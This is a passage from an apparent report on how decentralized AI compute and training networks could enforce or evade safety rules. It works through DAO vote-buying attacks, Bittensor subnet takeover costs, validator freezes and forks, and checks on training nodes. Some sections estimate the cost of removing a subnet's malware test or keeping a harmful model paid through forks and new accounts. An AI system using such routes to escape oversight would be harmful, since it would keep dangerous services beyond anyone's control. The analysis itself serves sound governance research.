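Buying that many tokens would push up the price, so the actual cost would be higher. But the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards and lose only as much as the price had fallen.

The usual defense of token voting is that someone who spends $21.5 million on votes and then wrecks the network also wrecks their own investment. This argument works fairly well for buyers, but it fails for borrowers, who get their collateral back while the lender takes the loss if the token falls. At 10% a year, interest on $21.5 million for a week is about $41,000. *Strategic Vote Timing* mentions voters who held a DAO's tokens for only one voting window, which is consistent with borrowing but doesn't prove it.

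An attacker who wants to block a safety rule would pay the same prices. Someone who earns a few million dollars a year from a model that writes malware might consider $41,000 a reasonable expense.

### Borrowed, forged and bought votes

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, had an emergency procedure that put a proposal into effect immediately if it was at least a day old and had two-thirds of the votes. On April 16, 2022, someone proposed sending the project's funds to their own account. The next day they borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Depositing the money in Beanstalk gave them more than three-quarters of all the votes. They then approved the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans.

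The lender Aave charged a 0.09% fee, so borrowing $1 billion cost around $900,000. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the thief kept roughly $76 million. Nobody recovered the money from the thief. Supporters raised new funds and restarted the project that August with a multisig carrying out decisions, so it again depended on a few signers.

Many DAOs block this attack by counting the tokens each voter held at a set time before the vote, so a loan that lasts one transaction comes too late. An ordinary loan still works if the voter holds the borrowed tokens at that time.

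On May 20, 2023, an attacker took control of the DAO of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The attacker, who did not have a majority when the vote began, submitted a proposal and told voters that it used the same code as one they had already approved. The proposal also had a hidden function that let the attacker delete the program after the vote and put a different one at the same address. The replacement gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 genuine ones.

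The attacker took 483,000 of the project's TORN tokens and sold many of them, and the DAO did not get those back. The attacker then proposed returning control, and the proposal took effect on May 26. The DAO recovered its voting system only because the attacker chose to return it.

The attacker could rewrite the voting rules but could not control the money that customers had deposited, because the programs holding it cannot be changed. Genuine token holders could not have shut those programs down either. If a network puts a model's payments in a program that nobody can change, token holders cannot stop the payments by voting.

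A trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys proposed moving 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into an investment product that the group ran. Earlier versions had failed, but Proposal 289 passed in July 2024 by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

Turnout was 13.2% of all tokens, about three times the median in the 2026 study, and opponents still lost by 48,555 votes. At about $48 per COMP, those votes were worth $2.3 million, less than a tenth of the money at stake. Humpy denied that this was an attack, and the proposal had followed every rule. Humpy withdrew it within days, before any money moved, in return for work on a plan to pay COMP holders a share of Compound's revenue. The treasury was safe because of this deal, in which Humpy had leverage because the proposal could be executed.

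### Taking over a Bittensor subnet

Since July 2026, people have been able to win control of a Bittensor subnet by locking up tokens. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains that without the rule, an owner could stop managing a subnet and keep collecting the owner's 18%. Covenant's departure in April made the problem urgent. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* presents the upgrade as the network's attempt to prevent a repeat.

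Each subnet has its own token, called alpha. A person who locks alpha builds up a score called conviction, which they assign to a hotkey, the working key of one participant. With a perpetual lock, the score starts at zero and climbs toward the amount locked. If a challenger locks L, the score after t days is

L × (1 − e^(−t/43))

so it reaches about 63% of L after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. The current owner does not have to wait. Tokens locked to the owner's hotkey count in full immediately.

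Under the July rule, which Arbos set out, ownership of a subnet more than a year old passed to the hotkey with the highest conviction once total conviction exceeded 10% of the subnet's outstanding tokens. A lone challenger who locked 12% of those tokens would reach the threshold in about 77 days, since solving 12 × (1 − e^(−t/43)) = 10 gives t = 43 × ln 6.

Because everyone's conviction counted toward the same total, an owner's defensive lock could help a challenger. If the owner had locked 4%, the challenger would have needed only 6% to bring the total to 10%. The challenger would have reached it after about 30 days, 47 days sooner than without the owner's lock, and with more conviction than the owner.

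The rule lasted about a month. Bittensor's V446 upgrade stopped counting burned tokens and tokens owned by the network itself when setting the 10% bar, which accidentally made takeovers cheaper (*The V446 Upgrade*, 2026). According to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026), a new rule took effect on August 14. A single hotkey now needs more than 18% of the remaining, "eligible" tokens, and other people's locks count only if they assign them to the challenger.

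| Challenger locks | Days to win, July rule | Days to win, August rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 77 | never |
| 20% | 30 | 99 |
| 25% | 22 | 55 |
| 36% | 14 | 30 |

These times assume that nobody else locks anything. They also depend on the 43-day figure in Bittensor's *Conviction locks*, which governance can change, so whoever controls Bittensor's administrator account can speed up or slow down every takeover. Taostats' *Conviction* lists 79 days, and at that rate a 20% lock would take about six months.

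Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates the cost of taking over each of the 88 subnets old enough to qualify. Under the August rule, the median cost is 3,915 TAO, about $1 million at the price TAO fell to after Covenant left. Five subnets would cost less than 1,000 TAO to take over, compared with 23 just before the rule changed. For 21 subnets, a buyer could not get enough tokens from the subnet's trading pool in one purchase at any price.

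An owner who pays attention can usually win, because the challenger's lock is visible on the chain for weeks and the owner can lock slightly more just before it matures, if they have the tokens. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* argues that challenges will succeed only in a few subnets, where the team has sold or given away most of its tokens and has no loyal holders to back it. In August, the owner's own hotkey had the most conviction on all 88 subnets, so nobody was close to testing the rule.

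Attackers may target small subnets. One subnet owner told TAO Daily for *Bittensor Subnet Owners on Conviction* that taking over a low-value subnet could be cheaper than buying a new slot. Someone might also be able to run a harmful service with little scrutiny on a subnet with few customers and an inattentive owner.

A takeover can remove a subnet's safety rules without anyone voting on them. Suppose an owner publishes scoring software that gives zero to any node whose model writes malware on request. The conditions for a takeover cover the subnet's age, the challenger's conviction and whether the challenger has a valid account, but they do not require a new owner to keep the malware test. A new owner could publish software without it the same day. Scoring validators could keep using the old version, but if those with most of the stake switched, the rest would have little effect on who got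 paid.

The new owner also has a financial reason to drop the test if it drives away customers, because somebody who has just spent $1 million on a subnet will want to recover the money. Since October 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to set their own share of a subnet's new tokens, up to 33%, and change it once a week.

People who care about safety could use the same rule to take over a subnet that serves a harmful model. They would have to buy enough of its tokens, wait at least a month even with a very large lock, and hope the owner did not notice. Some of their money would also go to the people they wanted to stop, because the subnet's owner and miners would be among the sellers. The Triumvirate could act far more quickly on an urgent problem by signing.

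### Approval unless 17 people object

Bittensor plans a network-wide voting system in which a change that gets past the Triumvirate takes effect unless enough people object, rather than needing enough support to pass, as in a DAO.

Only a group of up to 20 approved proposers could submit a change. The Triumvirate would have seven days to approve it with two of three votes. Two groups of 16 would then review it: the accounts with the most stake behind them, and the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. The review period would start at 24 hours and grow to as much as 48 as objections came in. The change would take effect immediately if 75% of the reviewers voted in favor, and would be canceled if 51% voted against. An earlier draft, reported in TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*, started with a delay of one hour.

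With 32 reviewers, 17 would have to object to reach 51%. That is the maximum, because Bittensor counts an account only once if it qualifies for both groups. If eight accounts qualified for both, there would be 24 reviewers and 13 objections would be enough. If the groups were identical, there would be 16 reviewers and nine objections would be enough. One wealthy holder with several accounts could also have several seats.

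A reviewer who misses a vote because they are asleep or traveling effectively votes yes. Suppose all 32 reviewers oppose a change, but each has an independent 50% chance of voting in time. The chance that at least 17 vote in time to block it is 43%, so it would pass more often than not. DAO turnout is usually far below 50%, although members of a small committee would probably vote more often than ordinary token holders.

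The proposers and the Triumvirate's three signers could use this procedure to stop payments to a subnet that hosts a dangerous model, and its supporters would have a day or two to find 17 objectors to block the decision. It would also make it easy to repeal a safety rule. Either use would depend on the proposers and the signers, because reviewers could reject a change but not suggest one.

None of this was running as of early December 2026. According to Bittensor, the review stage has no effect until its seats are filled. An account needs about 30 days of recorded stake to qualify for one of the groups, and if fewer than 16 accounts qualify, the group's membership does not change. If the chain did not start recording stake before launch, the Triumvirate could operate for a month or more without a check from that group.

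The takeover rule would also affect who reviews, because the owners of the top 16 subnets by price get seats, and anyone who took over one of those subnets could eventually get its seat. High-priced subnets are probably the hardest to take over, which limits the danger.

### Voting against one's own income

Even with high turnout and no vote buying, voters might not want a safety rule. Node operators earn money when people use a network, and they lose customers when a rule bans a popular model.

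Let R be the yearly revenue that a rule costs the whole network. Let L be the loss in the value of its tokens that the rule prevents in an average year, for example by avoiding a scandal or a lawsuit. A voter who owns a fraction h of the tokens and earns a fraction f of the revenue gains from the rule if

h × L > f × R

Suppose a rule costs the network $1 million a year and removes a 1% yearly risk of a $200 million fall in its tokens' value, so L is $2 million. An investor with 1% of the tokens and no share of the network's revenue gains $20,000 a year and should vote yes. A node operator with 0.1% of the tokens and 1% of the revenue gains $2,000 but loses $10,000, and should vote no. The rule benefits the network as a whole, but whether it passes depends on which of them votes.

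The formula leaves out harm to people outside the network. If a model makes sexual images of a woman without her consent, her suffering counts only as far as it affects the token price or the voters' consciences. Some voters have consciences, and some would worry about prosecution, so the formula is too pessimistic a prediction of how people vote. But a rule that depends on conscience or fear of prosecution has little support if most of the votes belong to a few investors who never look at what the network produces.

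Operators may also vote together without agreeing to. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating voters with closely aligned interests as a single bloc when measuring how decentralized a DAO is. By that measure, a thousand independent node operators who profit from a model could count as one voter on a proposal to ban it.

There seems to be no public record of token holders voting to remove an AI model because it was harmful. The closest evidence comes from votes about money. On the Cardano blockchain, stake pool operators produce blocks and charge the people who delegate coins to them. In August 2026, Cardano considered a package that would have lowered the pools' minimum fee. DRepTalk's *₳120M leaves the treasury as two governance votes reach their deadline* reports that the package had enough support from the delegates who represent coin holders, but not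 from the pools. It expired with 34.5% of the pools' stake in favor, according to DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Review*.

This looks like people protecting their income, though the package also changed memory limits for smart contracts, and some pools may not have voted. One supporter then submitted the fee cut by itself, in a form that pools can't vote on. An AI network could likewise exclude nodes that would lose money from voting on a safety rule. Someone would first have to decide who has a conflict of interest, and would have a lot of power over the result.

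Stakers on Solana, another blockchain, voted in August 2026 to cut the number of newly issued tokens faster, even though they earn those tokens. The proposal got 67.00% and needed 66.67%, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Governance Vote Backs Faster Disinflation After Bug Fix* (2026). Asymmetric Research estimated that it would have got 66.65%, and failed, if the developers had not first fixed a bug in the voting software. The vote is only partial evidence that token holders will accept a loss, because issuing fewer tokens makes their existing tokens scarcer. A ban on a harmful model might not compensate them in this way.

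Bittensor's subnets compete for the same new TAO, so cutting off one leaves more for the others. The 16 subnet owners in the planned review stage would therefore have a reason to approve payment cuts for a rival, whether or not its model was dangerous. They would also have a reason to reject a rule that made every subnet pay to test its models.

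## Validator freezes and forks

If enough block validators agree, they can refuse someone's transactions, stop the chain, or continue from a changed version of its history, without an administrator key or a token vote. Validators have mostly done these things to stop thieves. There seems to be no case of them doing so because of an AI model, so the evidence comes from thefts.

### How many validators it takes

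Many newer blockchains add a block only when validators with more than two-thirds of the stake sign it. Any two groups that each hold more than two-thirds of the stake share members who hold more than one-third. Two conflicting blocks can therefore both get enough signatures only if validators with more than one-third of the stake sign both. On chains with slashing, anyone can prove that validators signed both blocks, and those validators lose stake.

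The same rule gives a minority a veto, because the rest can't reach two-thirds without it.

| Stake acting together | What the group can do |
|---|---|
| Any amount | Leave a transaction out of the blocks its own members produce |
| One-third or more | Stop the chain, or keep a transaction off it by rejecting every block that contains it |
| More than two-thirds | Add blocks without anyone else, and so change the rules or the history |

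On Ethereum, if validators with a third of the stake go offline, the others keep producing blocks, but the blocks do not become final. Ethereum then drains the stake of the absent validators until those still taking part hold two-thirds of the stake again, so validators who strike lose money.

Validators' voting power depends on their stake, and a few operators may hold a third of the total. On Bittensor, the Foundation ran the block validators itself, so in July 2024 it could stop the chain without anyone else's agreement.

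### Freezing stolen money

On May 22, 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the thief moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators froze the rest.

At the time, a transaction on Sui could run only after validators with more than two-thirds of the stake had signed it. Each of the network's validators, a little over 100 in all, could keep a list of accounts whose transactions it would not sign. Once validators with a third of the stake had listed the thief's two accounts, the thief could not move the money in them, though everyone else could keep using the chain. By Cetus's own timeline, the freeze took effect a little over two hours after the theft began.

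Returning the money was harder, because moving it normally required the thief's signature. The Sui Foundation organized a vote on an upgrade that would let another address act as the thief's accounts for two transactions specified in the upgrade. The proposal would pass if validators with more than half of the stake voted yes or no, and the yes votes represented more stake than the no votes. The Foundation left its own stake out of the count. Voting opened on May 27 and ended two days later, the shortest time the rules allowed, with 90.9% of the stake in favor.

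The plan was to send the $162 million to a multisig that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two keys each. The Foundation intended to sign only if another signer could not, but its two keys and Cetus's two would have been enough to move the money without OtterSec.

The validators had frozen the money without a formal vote, and they voted only on where to send it. BNB Chain, a network closely linked to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, also acted first and planned to vote later. On October 6, 2022, an attacker forged a proof and took 2 million BNB, worth about $560 million, from a bridge, according to The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million*. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that "we have asked all validators to temporarily suspend" the chain (Fortune, 2022).

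The chain had 26 active validators out of 44 in total. BNB Chain (2022) wrote the next day that "decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped" and that it had stopped this one by contacting validators one by one. It said that their different time zones had caused a delay, but not how long it lasted. The Block puts the attack at around 22:00 UTC, and CoinDesk's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022) reports that the chain was running again by about 06:40 UTC, less than nine hours later.

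Blockworks' *Binance's Crypto Dips on Heels of Confirmed Exploit on BNB Chain* reports BNB Chain's estimate that the attacker got $70 million to $80 million off the chain. Other estimates were closer to $100 million. BNB Chain promised a vote on whether to freeze the stolen money. By then the software update that restarted the chain had already frozen the attacker's accounts, so the vote could only confirm the freeze or undo it.

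Validators stepped in at least twice more in 2026. Around the end of August, someone drove up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as collateral to borrow more than $75 million from Tectonic, a lending platform on the Cronos blockchain. Validators stopped Cronos for almost 24 hours and restarted it from a block before the attack. This erased every later transaction, including those of people who had nothing to do with Tectonic. White writes in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that the halt was relatively easy because Cronos has few validators and the exchange Crypto.com controls many of them.

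In September, an attacker spent $20,199 on tokens to pass a proposal on Neutron, a blockchain its developers had put into long-term maintenance. The proposal, "AI Agent Takeover", gave the attacker control of two applications holding about $9.5 million. Neutron paused, but some of the money had already reached the Cosmos Hub, a separate chain. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that the Hub's validators stopped it for more than 24 hours, although nobody had broken into the Hub itself, and that this secured 1.2 million of its ATOM tokens. White puts the figure at about 1.73 million in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* and adds that validators moved the tokens to a multisig run by a group of validator companies.

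| Case | What validators did | Interruption | Money kept from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | Stopped the chain, then froze accounts | Under nine hours | About $460–490 million of $560 million |
| Sui, May 2025 | Refused transactions from two accounts | None | $162 million of $223 million |
| Cronos, August 2026 | Stopped the chain and reversed its history | Almost 24 hours | About $69 million of $75 million |
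| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Stopped the chain and moved the tokens | Over 24 hours | About $7.6 million of $9.5 million, partly through Neutron's own pause |

In each case the attacker lost most of the money, so validators can enforce a decision when they agree on one. But BNB Chain and Cronos each had a few validators and a company that could reach them, and Sui had a foundation to organize its vote.

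Larger chains have not done the same. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance. The issuers of two dollar-backed tokens, Tether and Circle, froze about $1.8 billion of it within 40 minutes, using powers they hold over their own tokens. The hackers still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin two days later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which cites the analytics firm TRM Labs. No issuer can freeze those coins. Enough of Ethereum's validators or Bitcoin's miners could have refused to process transfers of them, but a far larger group would have had to agree, and many of its members think nobody should freeze anything.

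### Refusing transactions without a majority

The US Treasury sanctioned the privacy service Tornado Cash in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in 2025. In the meantime, many Ethereum blocks left out the service's transactions.

Most validators took ready-made blocks from specialist companies through intermediaries called relays, and signed each block before they could see which transactions it contained. Several relays, including the largest at the time, filtered out transactions involving the sanctioned addresses, so a few relay operators decided what hundreds of thousands of validators would publish.

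MEV Watch, a website that tracked the relays, found that the share of blocks from relays that filtered out Tornado Cash transactions peaked at about 79% in November 2022. The figure includes blocks produced when no such transaction was waiting, so it measures how many blocks would have excluded one.

Even at the peak, anyone could still use Tornado Cash. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds. If a share c of blocks exclude a transaction, and the rest accept it, each new block has a chance 1 − c of including it. On average this takes 1/(1 − c) blocks, so the expected wait in seconds is

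12 / (1 − c)

| Share refusing | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | Almost none |
| 79% | 57 seconds | About 1 in 130,000 |
| 90% | 2 minutes | About 1 in 200 |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 60% |

The formula assumes that each block is independent and that the transaction reaches the producers who would accept it. Real waits varied, but a Tornado Cash user could usually expect a delay of about a minute. Within a few months, the filtered share fell below half as validators moved to relays that didn't filter.

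To turn the delay into a ban, validators would have had to reject other validators' blocks that contained the transactions. On Ethereum that takes more than half of the stake, because the network follows the version of the chain with the most votes. The filtering relays changed only what went into their own blocks, and validators kept accepting blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions. The share of stake needed to block someone depends on the chain's rules. On Sui, a third was enough to stop the Cetus thief completely, because no transaction could run without signatures from validators holding two-thirds of the stake.

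By the same arithmetic, a partial boycott on an AI network would usually fail. Suppose a subnet pays people to host a model that writes malware. Its scoring validators post their grades to a chain once an hour, and some block validators want to keep those grades out. With 12-second blocks, there are 300 chances an hour to post the grades. Even if 99% of blocks leave them out, the chance that all 300 do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The grades would get through in about 19 hours out of 20, and the hosts would keep getting paid.

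A majority could block the grades, but the host of a harmful model can open a new account, so someone would also have to keep giving the block validators an up-to-date list of addresses. The Sui validators did not have this difficulty, because a thief's money sits in a particular account and freezing the account freezes the money. Reversing the chain's history would take back the hosts' income, but not the malware that customers had already downloaded.

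### Ethereum's split over The DAO

When validators disagree about enforcement, they may maintain two chains. A soft fork tightens the rules so that older software still accepts the new blocks, while a hard fork changes the rules in a way that older software rejects. Freezing an account can be done with a soft fork, but taking money out of it without the owner's signature usually needs a hard fork.

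The best-known split began with The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum whose members voted with tokens. On June 17, 2016, an attacker used a bug to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, into a copy of the fund. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, which left time to debate a response.

Developers first proposed a soft fork in which miners, who produced Ethereum's blocks at the time, would refuse any transaction that moved the money. Researchers then noticed that miners would have to run a transaction to learn whether it touched the fund, and would earn no fee if they refused it. An attacker could therefore make miners do unlimited work without paying them. The developers dropped the plan shortly before it was due to start.

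They replaced it with a hard fork that moved the ether to a program from which investors could withdraw it. In an informal online poll weighted by ether, 87% of votes supported the fork, but the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether, and a single address supplied roughly a quarter of the votes. The fork went ahead on July 20, 33 days after the theft, and most miners and businesses adopted it. Some refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the record, and they kept running the original chain as Ethereum Classic.

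Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now had the same number of coins on both chains. The attacker lost the stolen coins on Ethereum but kept them on Ethereum Classic. Those coins were worth far less, but the attacker still made a profit.

The smaller chain was also easier to attack, because fewer miners protected it. Attackers rewrote parts of its recent history in 2019 and 2020. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares the Sui vote to this episode. However, Sui's validators were nearly unanimous, and no sizable rival chain formed.

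A near-unanimous group can also pressure the few validators who hold out. In November 2025, validators on Gnosis Chain used a soft fork to freeze money stolen from Balancer, an exchange. On December 22 they recovered about $9.4 million of it through a hard fork. The next day Gnosis urged "remaining validators" to upgrade and "avoid penalties", according to Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty Post Balancer Hack Recovery Hard Fork* (2025). The penalty is presumably the ordinary one for being offline, since validators on the old software no longer help produce the majority's blocks, so validators who refused to upgrade because they objected to the decision would lose money in the same way as those whose computers had crashed.

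A minority that starts a fork cannot veto a transaction the way a third of Sui's stake could. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a newsletter for Bitcoin developers, summarizes a scenario in which miners with less than half of the computing power adopt a stricter rule and reject everyone else's blocks. Their chain falls behind and stalls, while the rest of the network continues as before.

### Exchanges and the Steem takeover

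Steem is a blockchain that pays people in its own token for writing and rating social media posts. Token holders use their staked tokens to elect the 20 main block producers, called witnesses. In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company that had launched Steem. Steemit owned about a fifth of all the tokens and had said it would not use them to control the network.

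The witnesses did not trust Sun to keep that promise. On February 23 they adopted a soft fork that froze Steemit's tokens before he could vote with them. On March 2, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked their customers' tokens and voted for a new set of witnesses, who released Steemit's tokens.

Zhao said Binance had thought the request was for a routine upgrade, and both Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. But the exchanges had also locked up deposits that customers might want back, because Steem returned staked tokens in weekly installments over 13 weeks.

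On March 20 the displaced witnesses and their supporters started a new chain, Hive. They copied Steem's software, posts and account balances but left out Steemit's tokens. Two months later, Steem's new witnesses used a hard fork to take about 23.6 million tokens from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to people who had supported Hive.

The freeze and the seizure used the same power. The original witnesses could call their freeze protection against a takeover, while Sun could call it theft of property he had just bought. The software enforced whichever list of accounts the current majority had written. A power to freeze the hosts of dangerous models would work the same way, and people would fight over who controlled the list.

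Exchanges also hold AI tokens for their customers. If a network let staked tokens choose its block validators, an exchange could use its customers' tokens to decide whether a safety rule stayed in force, even if it owned none itself.

### What an AI network can copy

If a network pays nodes to run a model that writes working malware and most participants want the model removed, they could fork the network and leave the model out of the new version. The model's supporters could keep the old version running or create their own fork. Both sides would want the same things from the original network, some of which are much easier to copy than others.

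| Part of the network | Can a fork copy it? |
|---|---|
| Code | Yes, if it is open source |
| Open weights | Yes. Anyone who has the file can copy it |
| Weights split among nodes, as in Agora | Only if someone has assembled the whole model |
| Account balances | Yes, but not what the tokens are worth |
| Dollar-backed tokens | No. The issuer chooses which chain's tokens to redeem |
| Customers, gateways and exchange listings | No. Each has to choose a side or support both |
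| Hardware | No. A machine working for one network is not available to the other |

Splitting a chain doubles the number of coins but not the number of GPUs. The dissenters therefore have to attract machines with a token that may be worth very little. Let E be the number of tokens a network pays its nodes each day, P the price of a token and k the daily cost of running a node. The network can support about

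N = E × P / k

nodes. If it pays out $100,000 a day and a node costs $50 a day, that makes 2,000 nodes. Now suppose the supporters of the malware model leave with a copy of everything, and their token trades at 2% of the original price. They can pay $2,000 a day, which supports 40 nodes.

Forty nodes may be plenty for inference, since a single machine can run a small fine-tuned model. Customers who pay for malware would provide income in addition to the tokens. The fork would have removed the harmful service from a large network, but the service could have kept operating.

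Training would be harder to keep going. Each node in the Covenant run needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which would cost about $576 a day at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour. The same $2,000 would pay for three nodes, whereas Covenant's rounds included 16.9 on average. To train at that scale, the supporters would need almost $10,000 a day, or a token worth about a tenth of the original. Otherwise, they would need an outside funder or volunteers.

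Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor is the nearest real example of a fork, although a company left and the chain did not split. Covenant AI kept its model but could not take Bittensor's token payments with it.

A fork that removes a harmful service is also slow to arrange. The DAO's investors had about four weeks to act because the attacker had to wait to withdraw the funds, whereas a dangerous model would keep answering requests throughout the debate. Everyone would have to hear about the split and pick a side, including node operators who set up a machine months ago and have not looked at it since.

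Networks that run on somebody else's blockchain can fork more easily. Solana's validators are unlikely to split their chain over Psyche, the training network that runs on it, but someone could put a second copy of Psyche's program on Solana with different rules, and nodes could move to it without any block validator's agreement. A new node would probably join whichever copy its software used by default, so the people who publish that software would have a lot of influence over which version survived.

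## Stopping or changing a training run

A blockchain keeps going as long as enough validators stay online, but a training run also needs somebody to choose the data, combine the nodes' work every few minutes and store the result. One company made most of these decisions in each of three of the best-known training runs over the internet: Nous Research's Consilience, on its Psyche network; Covenant-72B, on Bittensor; and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2.

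### Who controlled three runs

Psyche comes closest to running without a manager. The program on Solana that keeps its list of nodes, called the coordinator, also moves each run from one stage to the next. According to Nous Research, a run consists of epochs of, for example, 500 training steps, and each epoch goes as follows:

1. The coordinator waits until a minimum number of nodes has connected.
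2. The nodes download the current model, either from one another or from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.
3. The coordinator publishes a random number that determines which data each node trains on. The nodes train and send their compressed results directly to one another.
4. A few nodes, chosen as witnesses, report to the coordinator whose results arrived.
5. At the end of the epoch, some nodes upload the model to Hugging Face, and the cycle starts again.

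A run pauses if too many nodes leave or too few witnesses report. Nodes can therefore pause a run by leaving together. If a run has 24 nodes and needs at least 16, nine would have to leave. But the run resumes as soon as others replace them.

The account that creates a run has more direct control. Under Psyche's open-source code, as published in 2025, that account can pause the run, resume it and change its settings, and a designated account can refuse new nodes. Whoever holds a Solana program's upgrade key can also replace the program, unless its developers have given up the key.

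Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes smart contracts as coordinating runs "with no human intermediary". This is fair for the scheduling, but Nous chose the model and the data and, according to its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, screened the computers on the test network. Nous planned to train its 40-billion-parameter Consilience model on 20 trillion tokens. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion, and Nous then announced that Psyche would train several other models instead of concentrating on Consilience.

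In the Covenant run, nodes depended on a validator to tell them whose work to combine. Nodes had 20 minutes to train in each round, and Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging the results took about 70 seconds. If the validator had stopped publishing its choices, the run would probably have stalled within about 21 minutes. The team also made smaller updates when progress slowed and switched to better data near the end. It then fine-tuned the model into a chatbot without the network, so the team alone decided how the chatbot would learn to answer requests.

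Bittensor's signers could have cut off the run's payments, the kind of power at issue in Covenant's later dispute with Steeves. Neither the signers nor the Covenant team could have withdrawn the model, because the team also released intermediate checkpoints, and anyone with enough GPUs could have continued training from the latest one.

INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Strangers' computers ran the model on math and programming problems and uploaded the answers (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Prime Intellect's own cluster used the answers to update the model, and its servers sent the new version back out.

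The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as Prime Intellect's cluster, but they had no control over the run. A central program invited nodes and gave them tasks, and the servers that sent out the weights accepted connections only from active nodes. Prime Intellect could have ended the run by switching off its cluster. The contributors would still have had the last version of the full model they had downloaded, a 62-gigabyte file.

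| Run | Model | Who could supply computers | Who could have stopped the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Nodes that Nous approved | Nous, or enough nodes leaving together |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs; at least 70 nodes took part | The validator or the project's team; Bittensor's signers could have stopped the pay |
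| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion parameters, starting from an existing model, QwQ-32B | Anyone with a suitable GPU, for producing answers only | Prime Intellect |

### What the checks measure

An open run needs checks, because strangers might submit junk to collect rewards. The simplest check is to have two nodes do the same work and compare the results. Psyche's developers tried this, but honest nodes rarely get identical results, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently and the differences add up over billions of calculations.

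Nous therefore uses three measures of how similar two results are. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists. If two nodes each send 1,000 entries and 900 of them match, the index is 900 divided by the 1,100 distinct entries across both lists, or 82%. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the values, and the Hamming distance counts the positions where the two results differ. An attacker could get past any one of these measures, for example by shuffling the entries, but would find it harder to get past all three.

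Someone still has to set the similarity threshold. If it is too strict, honest nodes are punished, and if it is too loose, an attacker can push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Nous called a practical version of its verification "still an open problem" and said only experiments could show how far such an attacker could steer a run.

Covenant's scoring system, Gauntlet, measures whether a node's update improves the model's predictions, without repeating the node's work. It also checks that the node is online and working from the current model, and it keeps a ranking across rounds so that one lucky or unlucky test matters less. Gauntlet scales updates to the median size, so in a round with 20 updates, each node supplies about 5% of the change, however large an update it submits.

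INTELLECT-2 used a method called TOPLOC to check that workers had run the right model. While producing an answer, the worker saves a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times faster than producing the answer, because the validator processes the whole text at once. Jaghouar and colleagues also assigned problems by a fixed formula, so workers could not pick easy ones, and checked that workers had not cut answers short to save money. A worker that failed a check lost its stake and its place in the run.

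Verde, from the company Gensyn, settles disputes between nodes that did the same job. Each node records its progress, and a referee compares the records at the halfway point. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the remaining section until it finds the step where the records first differ, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps. It then finds the first calculation within that step on which the nodes disagree and repeats only that one.

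Verde gives the right answer if at least one node is honest, but it works only if honest nodes get identical results. Gensyn offers software that makes a model give the same outputs on different supported hardware and issues a receipt for each run.

Like the audits on an inference network, these methods test only whether a node did the work assigned to it. If the person who started a run included thousands of pages on making nerve agents in the training data, a node that trained on them as assigned would pass every check, and a node that refused would fail. Better verification would make harmful runs more reliable as well as harmless ones.

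### Adding a safety test to the scoring

A network could try to score safety as well. Let G be how much a node's update improves the model's predictions, H how much it increases some measure of harmful behavior, and λ how heavily the network weighs harm. The node's score could then be

G − λ × H

Each update changes the model very little, which makes it hard to identify the nodes that made it less safe. The batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues give imply that Covenant's run took roughly 5,500 rounds and combined about 92,000 updates. Suppose the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses fell from 90% to 40% over such a run. The average update would account for about 0.0005 percentage points of that drop. A test with 1,000 dangerous requests has a margin of error of about two to three percentage points, so it could not show which nodes were responsible.

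A validator could get a more sensitive measure by comparing how likely the model is to refuse the same requests before and after an update. But developers usually teach refusals after the first stage of training, as Covenant did in its offline fine-tuning. During the first stage, it would make more sense to test the model's knowledge, for example with questions about making pathogens.

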